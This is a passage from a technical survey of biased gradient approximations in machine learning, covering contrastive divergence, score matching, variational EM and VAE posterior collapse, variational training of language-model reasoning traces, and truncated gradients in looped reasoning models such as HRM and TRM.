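Persistent contrastive divergence, which Tijmen Tieleman introduced in 2008, continues the chains from where the previous update left them instead of restarting them. If the parameters change slowly enough, the chains can stay close to the model's distribution even with few steps per update. The method adds little overhead, since the program only has to store the chains' states.

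Persistent chains can also correct low energies far from the data. If a chain in the five-position example has reached position 5, every update raises the energy there until the chain leaves. But persistent chains can fail badly when the model has several separate peaks.

Suppose 80 per cent of the data are in a left peak and 20 per cent in a right one, and the model has a parameter z, the log-odds of the left peak. Suppose also that half the chains were in each peak when the peaks separated, and that chains can no longer cross between them. The update for z is the data's share on the left minus the chains' share, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 whatever the value of z. If z starts at zero, the likelihood rises until z reaches its correct value of log 4 ≈ 1.39, then falls as z keeps growing and the model ends up putting almost all its probability on the left.

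Ordinary contrastive divergence fails more mildly on the same problem. Its chains restart at the data, so 80 per cent of them are always on the left and the update for z is zero. z therefore stays at the value it had when the peaks separated.

Carbone and colleagues observed both failures. Their data came from two well-separated normal distributions in 50 dimensions, and their model had the same form, so they could compute its partition function exactly. Persistent chains and contrastive divergence both found the correct positions of the peaks. With persistent chains, one peak then disappeared from the model and the fit got worse again. With contrastive divergence, the fit stopped improving and the peaks' weights stayed wrong.

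### Reweighting the chains

Carbone and colleagues corrected the persistent chains with the Jarzynski equality, an identity from physics that relates the partition functions of two systems even if the change from one to the other is too fast for equilibrium. They gave each chain a weight and multiplied it by exp(−ΔE) whenever an update changed the energy at the chain's current position by ΔE, with a further correction for the finite size of the Langevin steps. They then used weighted averages in the gradient.

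In the two-peak example, raising z from 0 to log 4 gives each chain on the left four times the weight of a chain on the right. Half the chains are on each side, so the left side's weighted share is 4/(4 + 1) = 80 per cent. This matches the data's share, so z stops at the correct value even though no chain has crossed between the peaks.

The weighted averages converge to the exact values as the number of chains grows, provided the chains start as exact samples from the initial model. Such samples are easy to draw when that model is simple. The average weight also estimates how much the partition function has changed, so the program can track the likelihood during training.

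Unequal weights waste some of the chains. If half of 1,000 chains have weight 4 and half have weight 1, they are equivalent to only about 735 equally weighted chains. When this equivalent number gets too low, the program resamples, copying heavily weighted chains and deleting light ones. Carbone and colleagues advise against resampling early in training because it can eliminate a peak. Reweighting also can't help with a region that contains no chains.

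Reweighting the chains added little computing time in the experiments. Training on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 34 for ordinary persistent chains. Reweighting lowered the FID score, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 38.25 to 30.24. In a test with three handwritten digits in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1, both methods generated all three, but the reweighted chains recovered the proportions more accurately.

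### Removing the bias directly

Coupled chains remove the bias without requiring any single chain to converge. The program runs two chains, X and Y, with Y one step behind, and gives them shared random numbers so that they eventually meet and then move together. Suppose that from step τ onwards X at each step equals Y at the step before. For any quantity f, the estimate is

f(Xₖ) + [f(Xₖ₊₁) − f(Yₖ)] + … + [f(X_τ₋₁) − f(Y_τ₋₂)].

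Each bracket estimates how much the average would change with one more step, so together they correct for the steps the chain did not take. Once the chains meet, all later brackets are zero, so the program can stop. Under suitable conditions, the estimate is unbiased for any k. But the running time is random, and if the model has separate peaks, the chains may take a very long time to meet, so removing the bias can require more computing time and increase the variance.

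Another correction, described by Song and Kingma, restores the dropped term R by differentiating through the sampler's steps and estimating the entropy of its output. Backpropagation through the sampler takes extra memory and time, and the entropy is hard to estimate for images from a limited number of samples. Even if R were restored exactly, training would follow the gradient of CDₖ rather than the likelihood gradient. CDₖ and the likelihood can have different best parameters if the model can't match its data.

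### Score matching

Score matching needs no samples from the model. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density with respect to x, which for an energy-based model is −∇E. The partition function doesn't depend on x, so it disappears. The ideal objective is the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's. The data's score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it and leaves, apart from a constant, the average over the data of

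½‖∇E(x)‖² − Σ ∂²E/∂xᵢ².

For the energy E = θx²/2, this objective is θ²/2 times the average of x², minus θ. It is smallest when θ is one divided by the average of x², which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate for a normal distribution with mean zero.

Score matching requires second derivatives, which in general take time proportional to the square of the number of dimensions to compute. Song and Kingma describe two ways to reduce this time. Sliced score matching compares scores only along random directions, so the time grows linearly with the number of dimensions. Denoising score matching adds noise to the data and needs no second derivatives, but it learns the distribution of the noisy data. Using less noise reduces this error but makes the training objective more variable.

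A second drawback of score matching is that it is barely sensitive to the relative weights of separate peaks. If the left peak's share of the probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the density there is multiplied by a constant, so the gradient of its logarithm stays the same. The stalling of the parameter z is closely related, because for a single Langevin step with a small ε, the contrastive-divergence update is approximately ε²/2 times the gradient of the score-matching objective.

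Score-based generative models solve this by learning scores at several noise levels. With a lot of noise the peaks overlap, so the scores carry information about their relative weights. The sampler starts at that level and gradually reduces the noise. This works very well for generating images, but such models usually represent only the score, not an explicit energy.

Grathwohl and colleagues avoid both sampling and the model's second derivatives by training a second network, a critic, to detect differences between the model and the data. The energy network is then trained to reduce the difference the critic finds. This creates a new inner optimization problem, because the critic has to be close to optimal before each update of the energy network. With their choice of penalty, the optimal critic is proportional to the difference between the model's score and the data's score. With that critic,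 the objective is the score-matching objective multiplied by a constant, so distributions with separate peaks remain a problem.

### When a few steps are enough

Recent theory gives conditions under which contrastive divergence loses little. Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025), in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms*, use the fact that the bias shrinks as the parameters approach the truth, because the chains then start closer to the model's own distribution. They show that the bias is at most

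αᵏ σC × (distance from the true parameters),

where α is the largest fraction of a sampling error that can remain after one step, σ measures the spread of the features, and C measures how quickly the model's distribution changes with its parameters. The exact gradient pulls the parameters back with a strength of at least μ times the same distance, where μ is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood. If αᵏσC is less than μ, the pull wins.

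The number of steps required depends heavily on α. For example, if μ = 0.1 and σC = 10, the condition requires 44 steps when α is 0.9 and 459 when α is 0.99. A sampler as slow as the one in the five-position example has an α of about 0.9999 and requires about 46,000 steps.

Under this condition, when training uses each example once, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, the best possible rate. The earlier guarantee was a rate of n^(−1/3), at which reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100. If training also averages the parameters over all its updates and k grows in proportion to log n, the variance is eventually at most four times the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. When training reuses examples, Glaser and colleagues prove a rate slower by only a factor of √(log n), under some further assumptions.

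These results assume that the score is linear in the parameters, that the parameters stay in a bounded region, and that α is below 1 throughout that region. They also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data's true distribution. The three-node model violates this last assumption, and with k = 1 it would converge to J = 0.378 however much data it was trained on. Deep networks violate the assumption that the score is linear in the parameters.

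For persistent chains, Valsecchi Oliva and colleagues prove error bounds that do not get worse as training continues. They analyse a variant that also adds a little noise to the parameters. The bound has three parts: one for how slowly the chains move relative to the parameters, one for the finite step size, and one for the added noise, which shrinks as the number of chains N grows.

In the simplest example, the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean. For this model, slow chains in the continuous-time version of the method do not bias the fitted mean away from the exact maximum-likelihood answer, but they do increase its variance. The variance is (1 + 2s)/N, where s is the speed of the parameters relative to the chains.

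The general bounds allow a likelihood with several local maxima, but one of their assumptions implies that the energy is strongly convex in x for any fixed parameters. The model distribution then has only one peak, so the bounds do not cover the two-peaked models on which persistent chains collapse.

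## Approximate posteriors in models with hidden variables

Contrastive divergence estimates an average under the model. Training a model with hidden variables also requires an average over the possible values of those variables, which are not in the data. For example, a model of news articles may give each article an unrecorded topic, and a model of a noisy signal may include the clean signal behind it. When training infers these hidden values approximately, the parameters shift towards values that suit the approximation.

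### A lower bound and its gap

Let x be the data, z the hidden variables and θ the parameters. The model draws z from a distribution p(z), called the prior, then draws x given z. The posterior p(z | x) is the distribution of the hidden variables once x is known. Computing the likelihood p(x) requires summing p(x, z) over every possible z, which is usually infeasible.

Take any distribution q(z) as a stand-in for the posterior. Then

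log p(x) = L(q, θ) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)),

where L is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z) under q. The divergence is never negative, so L is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. It is known as the variational lower bound or ELBO (evidence lower bound), and the divergence is its gap.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) raises L in two alternating steps. The E-step sets q to the exact posterior, which reduces the gap between L and the log-likelihood to zero. The M-step then holds q fixed and changes θ to raise L. The gap can't become negative, so the M-step raises the log-likelihood at least as much as it raises L.

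Variational EM is for models whose posterior is too hard to compute. Its E-step finds the best q within a simpler family, often one that treats the hidden variables as independent. This leaves a gap between L and the log-likelihood, so the M-step can raise L either by raising the log-likelihood or by shrinking the gap. Shrinking the gap means choosing parameters whose posterior is closer to the simpler family.

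The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the posterior is a normal distribution over two variables with correlation ρ. The best factorised q has the right means, but its variances are too small by a factor of 1 − ρ², and the gap is

−½ ln(1 − ρ²).

This is zero at ρ = 0, 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. So training can select a parameter setting that makes the hidden variables uncorrelated even if it fits the data up to 0.83 nats worse per example than one with ρ = 0.9.

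### Noise that is not there

Suppose x = z₁ + z₂ + noise, where the hidden variables z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals. The only parameter is the noise variance s, whose true value is 0.5, so x has variance 2.5. Once x is known, z₁ and z₂ are no longer independent, because a larger z₁ requires a smaller z₂ to explain the same x. Their posterior correlation is −1/(1 + s), or −0.67 at the true s.

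The M-step sets s to the average of (x − z₁ − z₂)² under q. At s = 0.5, the exact posterior gives 0.1 from the squared error at the posterior means plus 0.4 from uncertainty about z₁ + z₂, so s stays at 0.5. The factorised q has the same means but omits the negative correlation between z₁ and z₂, which makes their sum less uncertain than either variable alone. It therefore puts the variance of the sum at 0.67 instead of 0.4, and the M-step raises s to 0.77. Further rounds raise s until it reaches 1.91.

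| Noise variance s | Posterior correlation | Log-likelihood | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | −0.67 | −1.877 | 0.294 | −2.171 |
| 1.91 (fitted) | −0.34 | −1.920 | 0.063 | −1.983 |

Training gives up 0.043 nats of likelihood to reduce the gap by 0.231 nats. The fitted noise variance is almost four times too large. More data would not help, because both columns are averages per observation.

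### Time series and the tightest bound

Hidden variables in a time series are usually strongly correlated from one moment to the next. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) studies how variational EM affects models with such correlations. An earlier version, *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani, 2008), works out a case small enough to solve exactly.

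One of the two problems is that a q factorised over time greatly underestimates the uncertainty in the hidden values. Suppose each hidden value is 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise of variance 1, and the observations carry no information. The true variance of each hidden value is then about 50, but the factorised q gives about 0.5 because it treats the neighbouring values as known exactly. As the coefficient rises towards 1, q's variance shrinks even though the true variance grows.

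The other problem is biased parameters. The 2008 model has two independent hidden sequences of two steps each. In each sequence, the second value is λ times the first plus noise. The only data are the sum of the two sequences plus observation noise. Turner and colleagues compared three approximations, which separate the two sequences, the two time steps, or all four variables (mean field). The table follows from their formulas for unlimited data, when training learns one parameter and keeps the others at their true values.

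| What q treats as independent | Gap at the true parameters | Fitted λ (true value 0.9) | Fitted noise variance (true value 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sequences | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| The two time steps | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Everything | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The approximation with the tightest bound gets the noise variance wrong by a factor of nearly three, while mean field, which has the loosest bound, gets it almost exactly right. The error depends on how the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood changes with the noise variance, not on the size of the gap. Treating the sequences as independent makes the gap shrink as the noise grows, as in the example with z₁ and z₂, while treating the time steps as independent makes it shrink as the noise falls. Mean field does both, and here the two effects nearly cancel.

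That cancellation is partly luck. Turner and colleagues found that the least biased approximation depends on which parameter is being learned and on the true values, and that all three approximations underestimate λ. Cheema proved in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* that, for one flexible class of time-series models, the approximation must go beyond mean field to avoid excessive bias in the noise of the hidden process.

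Replacing q with a single best guess for the hidden variables is even worse. In the same model, the fitted observation noise goes to zero, because training can choose hidden values that fit the data perfectly.

### Two sources of the gap in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses two neural networks. A decoder turns z into a distribution over x, and an encoder turns x into the mean and variance of a normal distribution q(z | x). Finding q for an example takes one pass through the encoder instead of a separate optimisation, so people call this amortised inference.

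The gap now has two parts. The approximation gap remains even with the best q in the family. The amortisation gap is the extra loss because the encoder doesn't find that best q. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both on trained models by optimising q separately for each of up to 1,000 training images. With a factorised normal q, the gaps in nats were:

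| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder has adapted to the approximation. Cremer and colleagues also trained an MNIST model with a much more flexible q. For that model, the best factorised q gave a bound 24.60 nats below the log-likelihood, compared with 1.43 nats for the model trained with a factorised q. So training with a factorised q had produced a posterior that was close to factorised, as the two-variable calculation predicts.

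Using the factorised q did little harm to the fit. The estimated log-likelihood was −89.80 with the factorised q and −88.94 with the flexible one, and on CIFAR-10 the factorised q did slightly better. A neural decoder can represent nearly the same distribution in many ways, so training can often find one that has a simple posterior and fits almost as well. In the model with z₁ and z₂, by contrast, the only way to reduce the correlation was to add noise.

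The early part of training seems to matter most. These models used a warm-up schedule that introduces the entropy of q gradually. When the model was trained with the flexible q but without warm-up, the best factorised q was only 2.73 nats short for that model, so training had hardly used the available flexibility.

### An encoder that lags behind

In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, q(z | x) and the true posterior both equal the prior for every x. The gap is then zero, but z carries no information about x and the decoder ignores it. This often happens in text models, whose decoders can predict each word from the previous ones without using z.

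*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traced the collapse to the encoder's slowness. At the start of training, x and z are nearly independent under both the encoder and the decoder. The decoder then begins to use z, so the true posterior moves away from the prior while the encoder's q is still close to it. The decoder can close the gap between q and the true posterior by ignoring z again. If the pressure to do so outweighs the gain in likelihood from using z, training ends in a local optimum where z has no effect. He and colleagues saw this sequence when they plotted the means of q and of the true posterior during training on an artificial dataset with a single hidden variable.

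As a remedy, they run an inner loop before each decoder update, which updates the encoder until the bound stops improving, usually after 30 to 100 updates. They return to ordinary training when the information that z carries about x stops rising, typically within five passes through the data.

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that improves q for each example separately. It starts from the encoder's output, takes 10 or 20 gradient steps on the bound, and backpropagates through those steps, as Domke did with message passing. For their comparison of the methods, He and colleagues used questions and answers from Yahoo. In the table, lower loss is better, and the KL columns give the divergence of q from the prior, which is zero after a collapse. The warm-up here gradually raises the weight of that divergence in the bound.

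| Training | Loss | KL | Loss with warm-up | KL with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | 328.0 | | | |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 328.6 | 0.0 |
| Per-example steps (10) | 329.2 | 0.1 | 327.2 | 5.2 |
| Encoder inner loop | 328.2 | 5.6 | 326.7 | 5.7 |

Without the warm-up, the inner loop prevented collapse but per-example steps did not. Total training took 5.4 hours for the ordinary VAE, 11.8 with the inner loop and 53 with per-example steps. Stopping the inner loop too soon brings the problem back. On Yelp reviews, ten encoder updates per decoder update left a KL of 1.1, while 30 gave 3.6, close to the 3.8 at convergence.

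Both methods also make q more accurate, so the improvement might come from better inference at test time instead of better parameters. To test this on the Yahoo data, Kim and colleagues gave an ordinary VAE 40 gradient steps per example at test time. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error per word) fell only slightly, from 62.7 to 62.3. A model trained with 20 steps reached 60.4 with steps at test time and 62.0 without them. Most of the damage was therefore in the decoder's parameters, and better inference after training could not undo it. Backpropagating through the steps mattered too, since two versions that used 20 steps without backpropagating through them got 62.7 and 62.3.

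These gains look small when compared with a plain language model, which had a perplexity of 61.6. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the lagging-encoder explanation, but its method changes the encoder instead of adding an inner loop, and trains almost as fast as an ordinary VAE. A more accurate encoder is not always desirable, however. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a very expressive encoder makes a model generalise worse, and that limiting its capacity can keep both networks from overfitting.

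### Collapse with exact inference

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed that collapse can happen without any inference error. They studied a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. This model's log-likelihood has a simple formula, and they proved that the lower bound adds no local maxima to those of the log-likelihood.

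The likelihood itself can favour a collapse if the noise variance is fixed and too large. Suppose the data have variance 0.8 along some direction, and the model assumes noise of variance 1 in every direction. The noise alone predicts too much variance, and a hidden variable with weight w would raise the prediction to 1 + w². The best weight is therefore zero, even with exact inference. If the noise variance is also learned, training can reduce it below 0.8 and use the hidden variable to model the remaining variance.

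The proof relies on the fact that training can rotate the hidden variables in a linear VAE without changing the distribution of x. The example with z₁ and z₂ doesn't allow this because its weights are fixed. If they were free, training could, for instance, replace 1 and 1 with √2 and 0. The variance of x and the likelihood would stay the same, but the posterior correlation would be zero and the gap would vanish. With fixed weights, training can shrink the gap only by distorting s.

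Lucas and colleagues then trained deep VAEs on MNIST with 200 hidden variables. They counted a variable as collapsed if its q was within 0.01 nats of the prior for at least 99 per cent of images.

| Noise variance | Collapsed variables | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 89.9% | −1,450 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27.4% | −1,022 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3.3% | −3,697 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 73.8% | −1,022 |
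| Learned, starting at 1 | 47.9% | −1,011 |
| Learned, starting at 0.001 | 27.0% | −1,039 |

Noise has a large effect on collapse in the deep networks, as it does in the linear model. In the linear model, its starting value should not matter once training learns the noise. It does matter in the deep networks, so they have local optima that the theory doesn't cover. The best model also left nearly half of its variables unused, so a low collapse rate is not a good goal in itself.

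The two explanations apply to different models and are compatible. He and colleagues kept the objective and networks the same and changed only how often they updated the encoder. They reached a better value of the same bound, so the likelihood can't have been the sole cause of collapse in their text models. Lucas and colleagues proved that removing the inference error would not always prevent collapse.

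### A language model's reasoning as a hidden variable

Since 2025, several papers have applied this framework to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The question is x, the reasoning trace is z, and the training data usually contain only the correct answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers the question correctly, summed over every trace it might write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both aim to maximise log p.

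Exact posterior samples are available here by a simple method. Let the model write traces and answers, and keep the ones with correct answers. The average gradient of their log-probability is ∇ log p. But ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, averages over all the attempts, including the failures. This gives

∇p = p ∇ log p,

so each question's gradient is multiplied by the model's accuracy on it. A question that the model gets right half the time has 50 times the weight of one that it gets right 1 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weighting in two widely used methods, fine-tuning on correct samples and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and call it a bias towards easier questions. It is a bias only with respect to log p. For someone who wants the highest average accuracy on the training questions, ∇p is the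 right gradient.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difference as a truncated series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and more samples per question make it possible to include more. In practice, the correction divides the summed gradient by the number of correct samples instead of the total number. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses this estimator, notes that a bias remains because a question with no correct sample contributes nothing. With N samples, the average update is ∇ log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

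| Update | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by all samples | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Divide by correct samples, N = 8 | 0.996 | 0.077 |
| Divide by correct samples, N = 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 |
| Exact gradient of log p | 1 | 1 |

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) generalises this. It shows that several common training rules each maximise some increasing function of p, and that using rejection sampling to find correct answers comes close to maximising log p.

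Reweighting doesn't help if the model never answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second model, q, which is given the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace leading to it. q is the counterpart of a VAE's encoder. They train q on traces that the main model wrote without the hint, weighted by how often each one leads to a correct answer. This objective penalises q for missing good traces, and they report that it prevents q from collapsing. The main model then learns from q's traces, using a bound that gets tighter with more traces per question.

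Traces written with the hint are distributed differently from traces written without it, so each one needs a weight. The correct weight is the probability that the trace leads to a right answer, multiplied by the ratio of the trace's probability without the hint to its probability with it. This ratio varies enormously when traces are thousands of tokens long, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, which they acknowledge adds some bias.

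The bias can be large. Suppose two traces of 1,000 tokens lead to correct answers equally often, but removing the hint makes each token 0.1 per cent less likely in one trace and 1 per cent less likely in the other. The exact weights differ by a factor of about 8,500, but the per-token weights differ by less than 1 per cent. The approximation therefore does little to discount a trace that the model would hardly ever write without the hint. The other part of the weight still removes traces that don't lead to the answer without the hint. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines on mathematics, coding and science questions with Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models.

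*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) addresses the traces that q leaves out. Penalizing q's divergence from the unhinted model stops q from generating traces that are improbable under that model, but it does not make q cover all the probable ones. Some of the reasoning that the model will use at test time may therefore get too little training. The paper's method couples the hinted and unhinted distributions instead of sampling from only one.

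Hiding the hint's influence is difficult. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures how much a trace depends on an answer that the model saw beforehand, using the trace's wording, how its generation unfolds and its statistical relation to the answer. The paper found that telling the model to disregard the answer while writing made the traces depend on it more strongly.

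## Gradients that assume the inner iteration has converged

A model can also reason without writing out a trace, by repeatedly applying the same layers to an internal state and computing the answer from the final state. Backpropagating through every step takes memory proportional to the number of steps, as in message passing. But if the state has stopped changing, a formula gives the gradient from the final state alone. Several recent models use only the first term of this formula, and some use it on states that are still changing.

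### The derivative at a fixed point

Let one step of the iteration replace the state z with F(z, θ), and let z* be a fixed point, so that z* = F(z*, θ). A small change in θ affects the right-hand side in two ways, directly and through z*. Let B be the derivative of F with respect to θ for a fixed z, and let J, the Jacobian, be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to z for a fixed θ. The derivative D of z* with respect to θ then satisfies

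D = JD + B, so D = (I − J)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. This method, implicit differentiation, needs only the fixed point and not the steps that led to it.

Solving this linear system is expensive for a large network. If the powers of J shrink to zero, the solution is also the sum of a series:

(I − J)⁻¹B = B + JB + J²B + J³B + …

Backpropagating through the last b steps at a fixed point gives the first b terms. The bias is the sum of the remaining terms, Jᵇ(I − J)⁻¹B. The one-step gradient keeps only B, treating the state before the last step as a constant.

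Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on this bias in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. If J shrinks every vector to at most κ times its length, with κ below 1, the error in the gradient is at most κᵇ/(1 − κ) times the product of the sizes of B and the loss gradient. For κ = 0.9, the bound is nine times that product with one step and takes 66 steps to fall below 1 per cent of it.

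### An unconverged state and a shortened derivative

The formula can give the wrong gradient because the state has not converged or because the derivative leaves out terms, and these two errors have different effects. Suppose the state is a single number z, each step replaces z with 0.9z + θ, and the loss is ½(z − 10)². The fixed point is z = 10θ, so θ = 1 minimizes the loss there.

| State | Derivative of the state | θ when training stops | Output if the iteration then converges |
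|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | Exact (10) | 1 | 10 |
| Converged | Last step only (1) | 1 | 10 |
| Ten steps from zero | All ten steps (6.51) | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| Ten steps from zero | Last step only (1) | 1.54 | 15.4 |

Stopping the iteration early changes the answer, and a more accurate derivative doesn't correct that. Shortening the derivative only makes learning slower. With a single state variable and J between −1 and 1, the one-step gradient has the right sign because 1/(1 − J) is positive.

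A state that has stopped changing is not enough to show that the gradient is right. Even when the state has converged exactly, backpropagating through the whole run can give a different gradient from implicit differentiation, because it differentiates a finite run rather than a fixed point. In an example from Huang, Shi and colleagues, z starts at zero and each step replaces it with az + (1 − a)e, where e depends on θ. If e is zero at the current θ, the state starts at its fixed point and never moves, but with a = 0.9 the derivative through five steps is only 41 per cent of the fixed point's derivative.

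### An update in the wrong direction

With two state variables, the one-step gradient can point the wrong way even at an exact fixed point. Let each step replace z₁ with 5z₂ + θ₁ and z₂ with θ₂. The iteration converges after two steps, at z₂ = θ₂ and z₁ = θ₁ + 5θ₂. Here B = I and J = [[0, 5], [0, 0]]. Let the loss be ½r², where r = z₁ − 3z₂ + 1, and let both parameters start at zero, so r = 1.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the state is (1, −3), and since B = I, this is also the one-step gradient. But at the fixed point r = θ₁ + 2θ₂ + 1, so the true gradient is (1, 2). The one-step rule includes the direct effect of θ₂ on z₂ but omits its effect on z₁, which is five times as large. As a result, the one-step rule raises θ₂ when gradient descent should lower it.

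With a step size of 0.1, the true gradient halves r at every update, while the one-step rule multiplies it by 1.5. After ten updates, r is 0.001 with the true gradient and 58 with the one-step rule. Keeping two terms of the series would give the exact gradient, because J² = 0.

Huang, Shi and colleagues note that truncated backpropagation always gives the exact gradient of a well-defined objective, the loss with the earlier state held constant. This is also true here, where the first one-step update reduces r from 1 to exactly 0 if the old value z₂ = 0 stays in the equation for z₁. But when the iteration runs again with the new parameters, z₁ changes as well and r becomes 1.5.

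*JFB* (Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) proved that the one-step gradient reduces the loss if the step size is small enough and two main conditions hold. One is that the iteration is a contraction, which means that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most γ, where γ is below 1. The example violates this condition because a difference of 1 in z₂ becomes a difference of 5 in z₁ at the next step.

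The proof is short when B = I. Let g be the one-step gradient and G the true one. Then g = (I − Jᵀ)G, so

g · G = ‖G‖² − G · JᵀG ≥ (1 − γ)‖G‖²,

which is positive. The two gradients are therefore less than 90 degrees apart.

For a general B, the other condition is that the parameters can move the state in every direction about equally easily. Without it, the one-step gradient can have the wrong sign even when the iteration is a contraction. Suppose z₁ = 0.9z₂, z₂ = θ, and the loss is z₁ − 0.5z₂. Increasing θ by 1 increases the loss by 0.4, but the one-step gradient is −0.5. The condition fails here because θ, the only parameter, has no direct effect on z₁.

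This second condition is strict. For γ = 0.9, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from B and the output layer's derivatives can't exceed 1.11. Wu Fung and colleagues did not enforce the condition in their experiments, and their networks were still competitive with other fixed-point networks of the same size. They suggest that the worst case is rare and that averaging over many training examples helps. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) also relies on contraction to justify truncated backpropagation, and treats the choice of b as a tradeoff between accuracy and computing time.

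### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the one-step gradient to a network that solves puzzles. The network, HRM, has a low-level module that updates its state at every step and a high-level module that updates once per cycle. In the experiments, each segment had two cycles, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update, for a total of six updates. Training backpropagated through only each module's last update in the segment.

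After each segment, the program measured the loss, updated the parameters and started the next segment from the state it had reached, without passing gradients back to the previous segment. HRM, which had 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles, solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

Wang and colleagues justified the one-step gradient by implicit differentiation, assuming that the states converge. But they designed HRM to avoid converging too soon, since a settled network does no further useful computation. Each high-level update gives the low-level module a new problem and restarts its convergence. This design makes the assumption behind the gradient less likely to hold.

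*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) points out that HRM's published residuals, which measure how much each update still changes the state, stayed well above zero. Those residuals came from a run with seven cycles of seven low-level updates, far more than the actual experiments used. HRM makes only four updates before it applies a formula that assumes convergence.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursion Model (TRM), uses a single two-layer network. One recursion updates a working state six times and then the answer once. The program runs three recursions and backpropagates through all seven updates of the last one. On Sudoku-Extreme, the results were:

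| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM, one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| TRM, gradient through a full recursion | 87.4% |
| TRM, gradient through a full but shorter recursion | 73.7% |

The one-step version ran the same forward computation as the 87.4 per cent version, so the 31-point difference comes from the gradient. The version in the last row, with two recursions of two working-state updates each, had less than a third of the depth but still beat the one-step version by 17 points. This result fits an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Jolicoeur-Martineau cites. In that analysis, recursion within a segment raised HRM's accuracy on another set of puzzles only from 35.7 per cent, with a single forward pass, to 39.0 per cent.

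TRM also truncates its gradients, which do not pass back to the first two recursions or to earlier segments. The comparison shows that one step was too short, but not whether exact gradients would be better still. The full series evaluated at the final state would not have been the right gradient either, because the states had not converged.

### Leaving the right answer and settling on a wrong one

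A model that has found the solution should stay there. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this by giving HRM completed Sudokus with one row or one cell removed. It kept its correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Sometimes it found the solution in the first two segments and then changed it, and sometimes it failed at every segment although only one cell was missing. On the hard test puzzles, however, later segments left correct answers unchanged.

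Ren and Liu partly blame the one-step gradient. Each segment trains separately to solve a very hard puzzle, so the model gets little practice at finishing an almost complete one until late in training. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden cells filled in. This removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Since this fix changed the data and kept the one-step gradient, unfamiliarity with easy puzzles may explain much of the problem.

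HRM also sometimes settled on a wrong grid. Ren and Liu describe these false fixed points as local optima of a rough error measure, the number of conflicts in the grid. The state may stay at one for many segments or forever. Combining the easier puzzles with random changes to the input and several saved versions of the model raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent by giving the model more chances to reach the right fixed point.

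Implicit differentiation describes how a fixed point moves when the parameters change, but not which fixed point the iteration will reach. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) trained a model to stay at its answer by measuring the loss at several late steps and penalising any remaining change in the state. The model still settled on stable but incorrect grids for a few new Sudokus. Training runs averaged about 32 steps, while test runs could last up to 35,000, so training didn't guarantee how the model would behave in the longer runs.

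### When a shorter gradient works better

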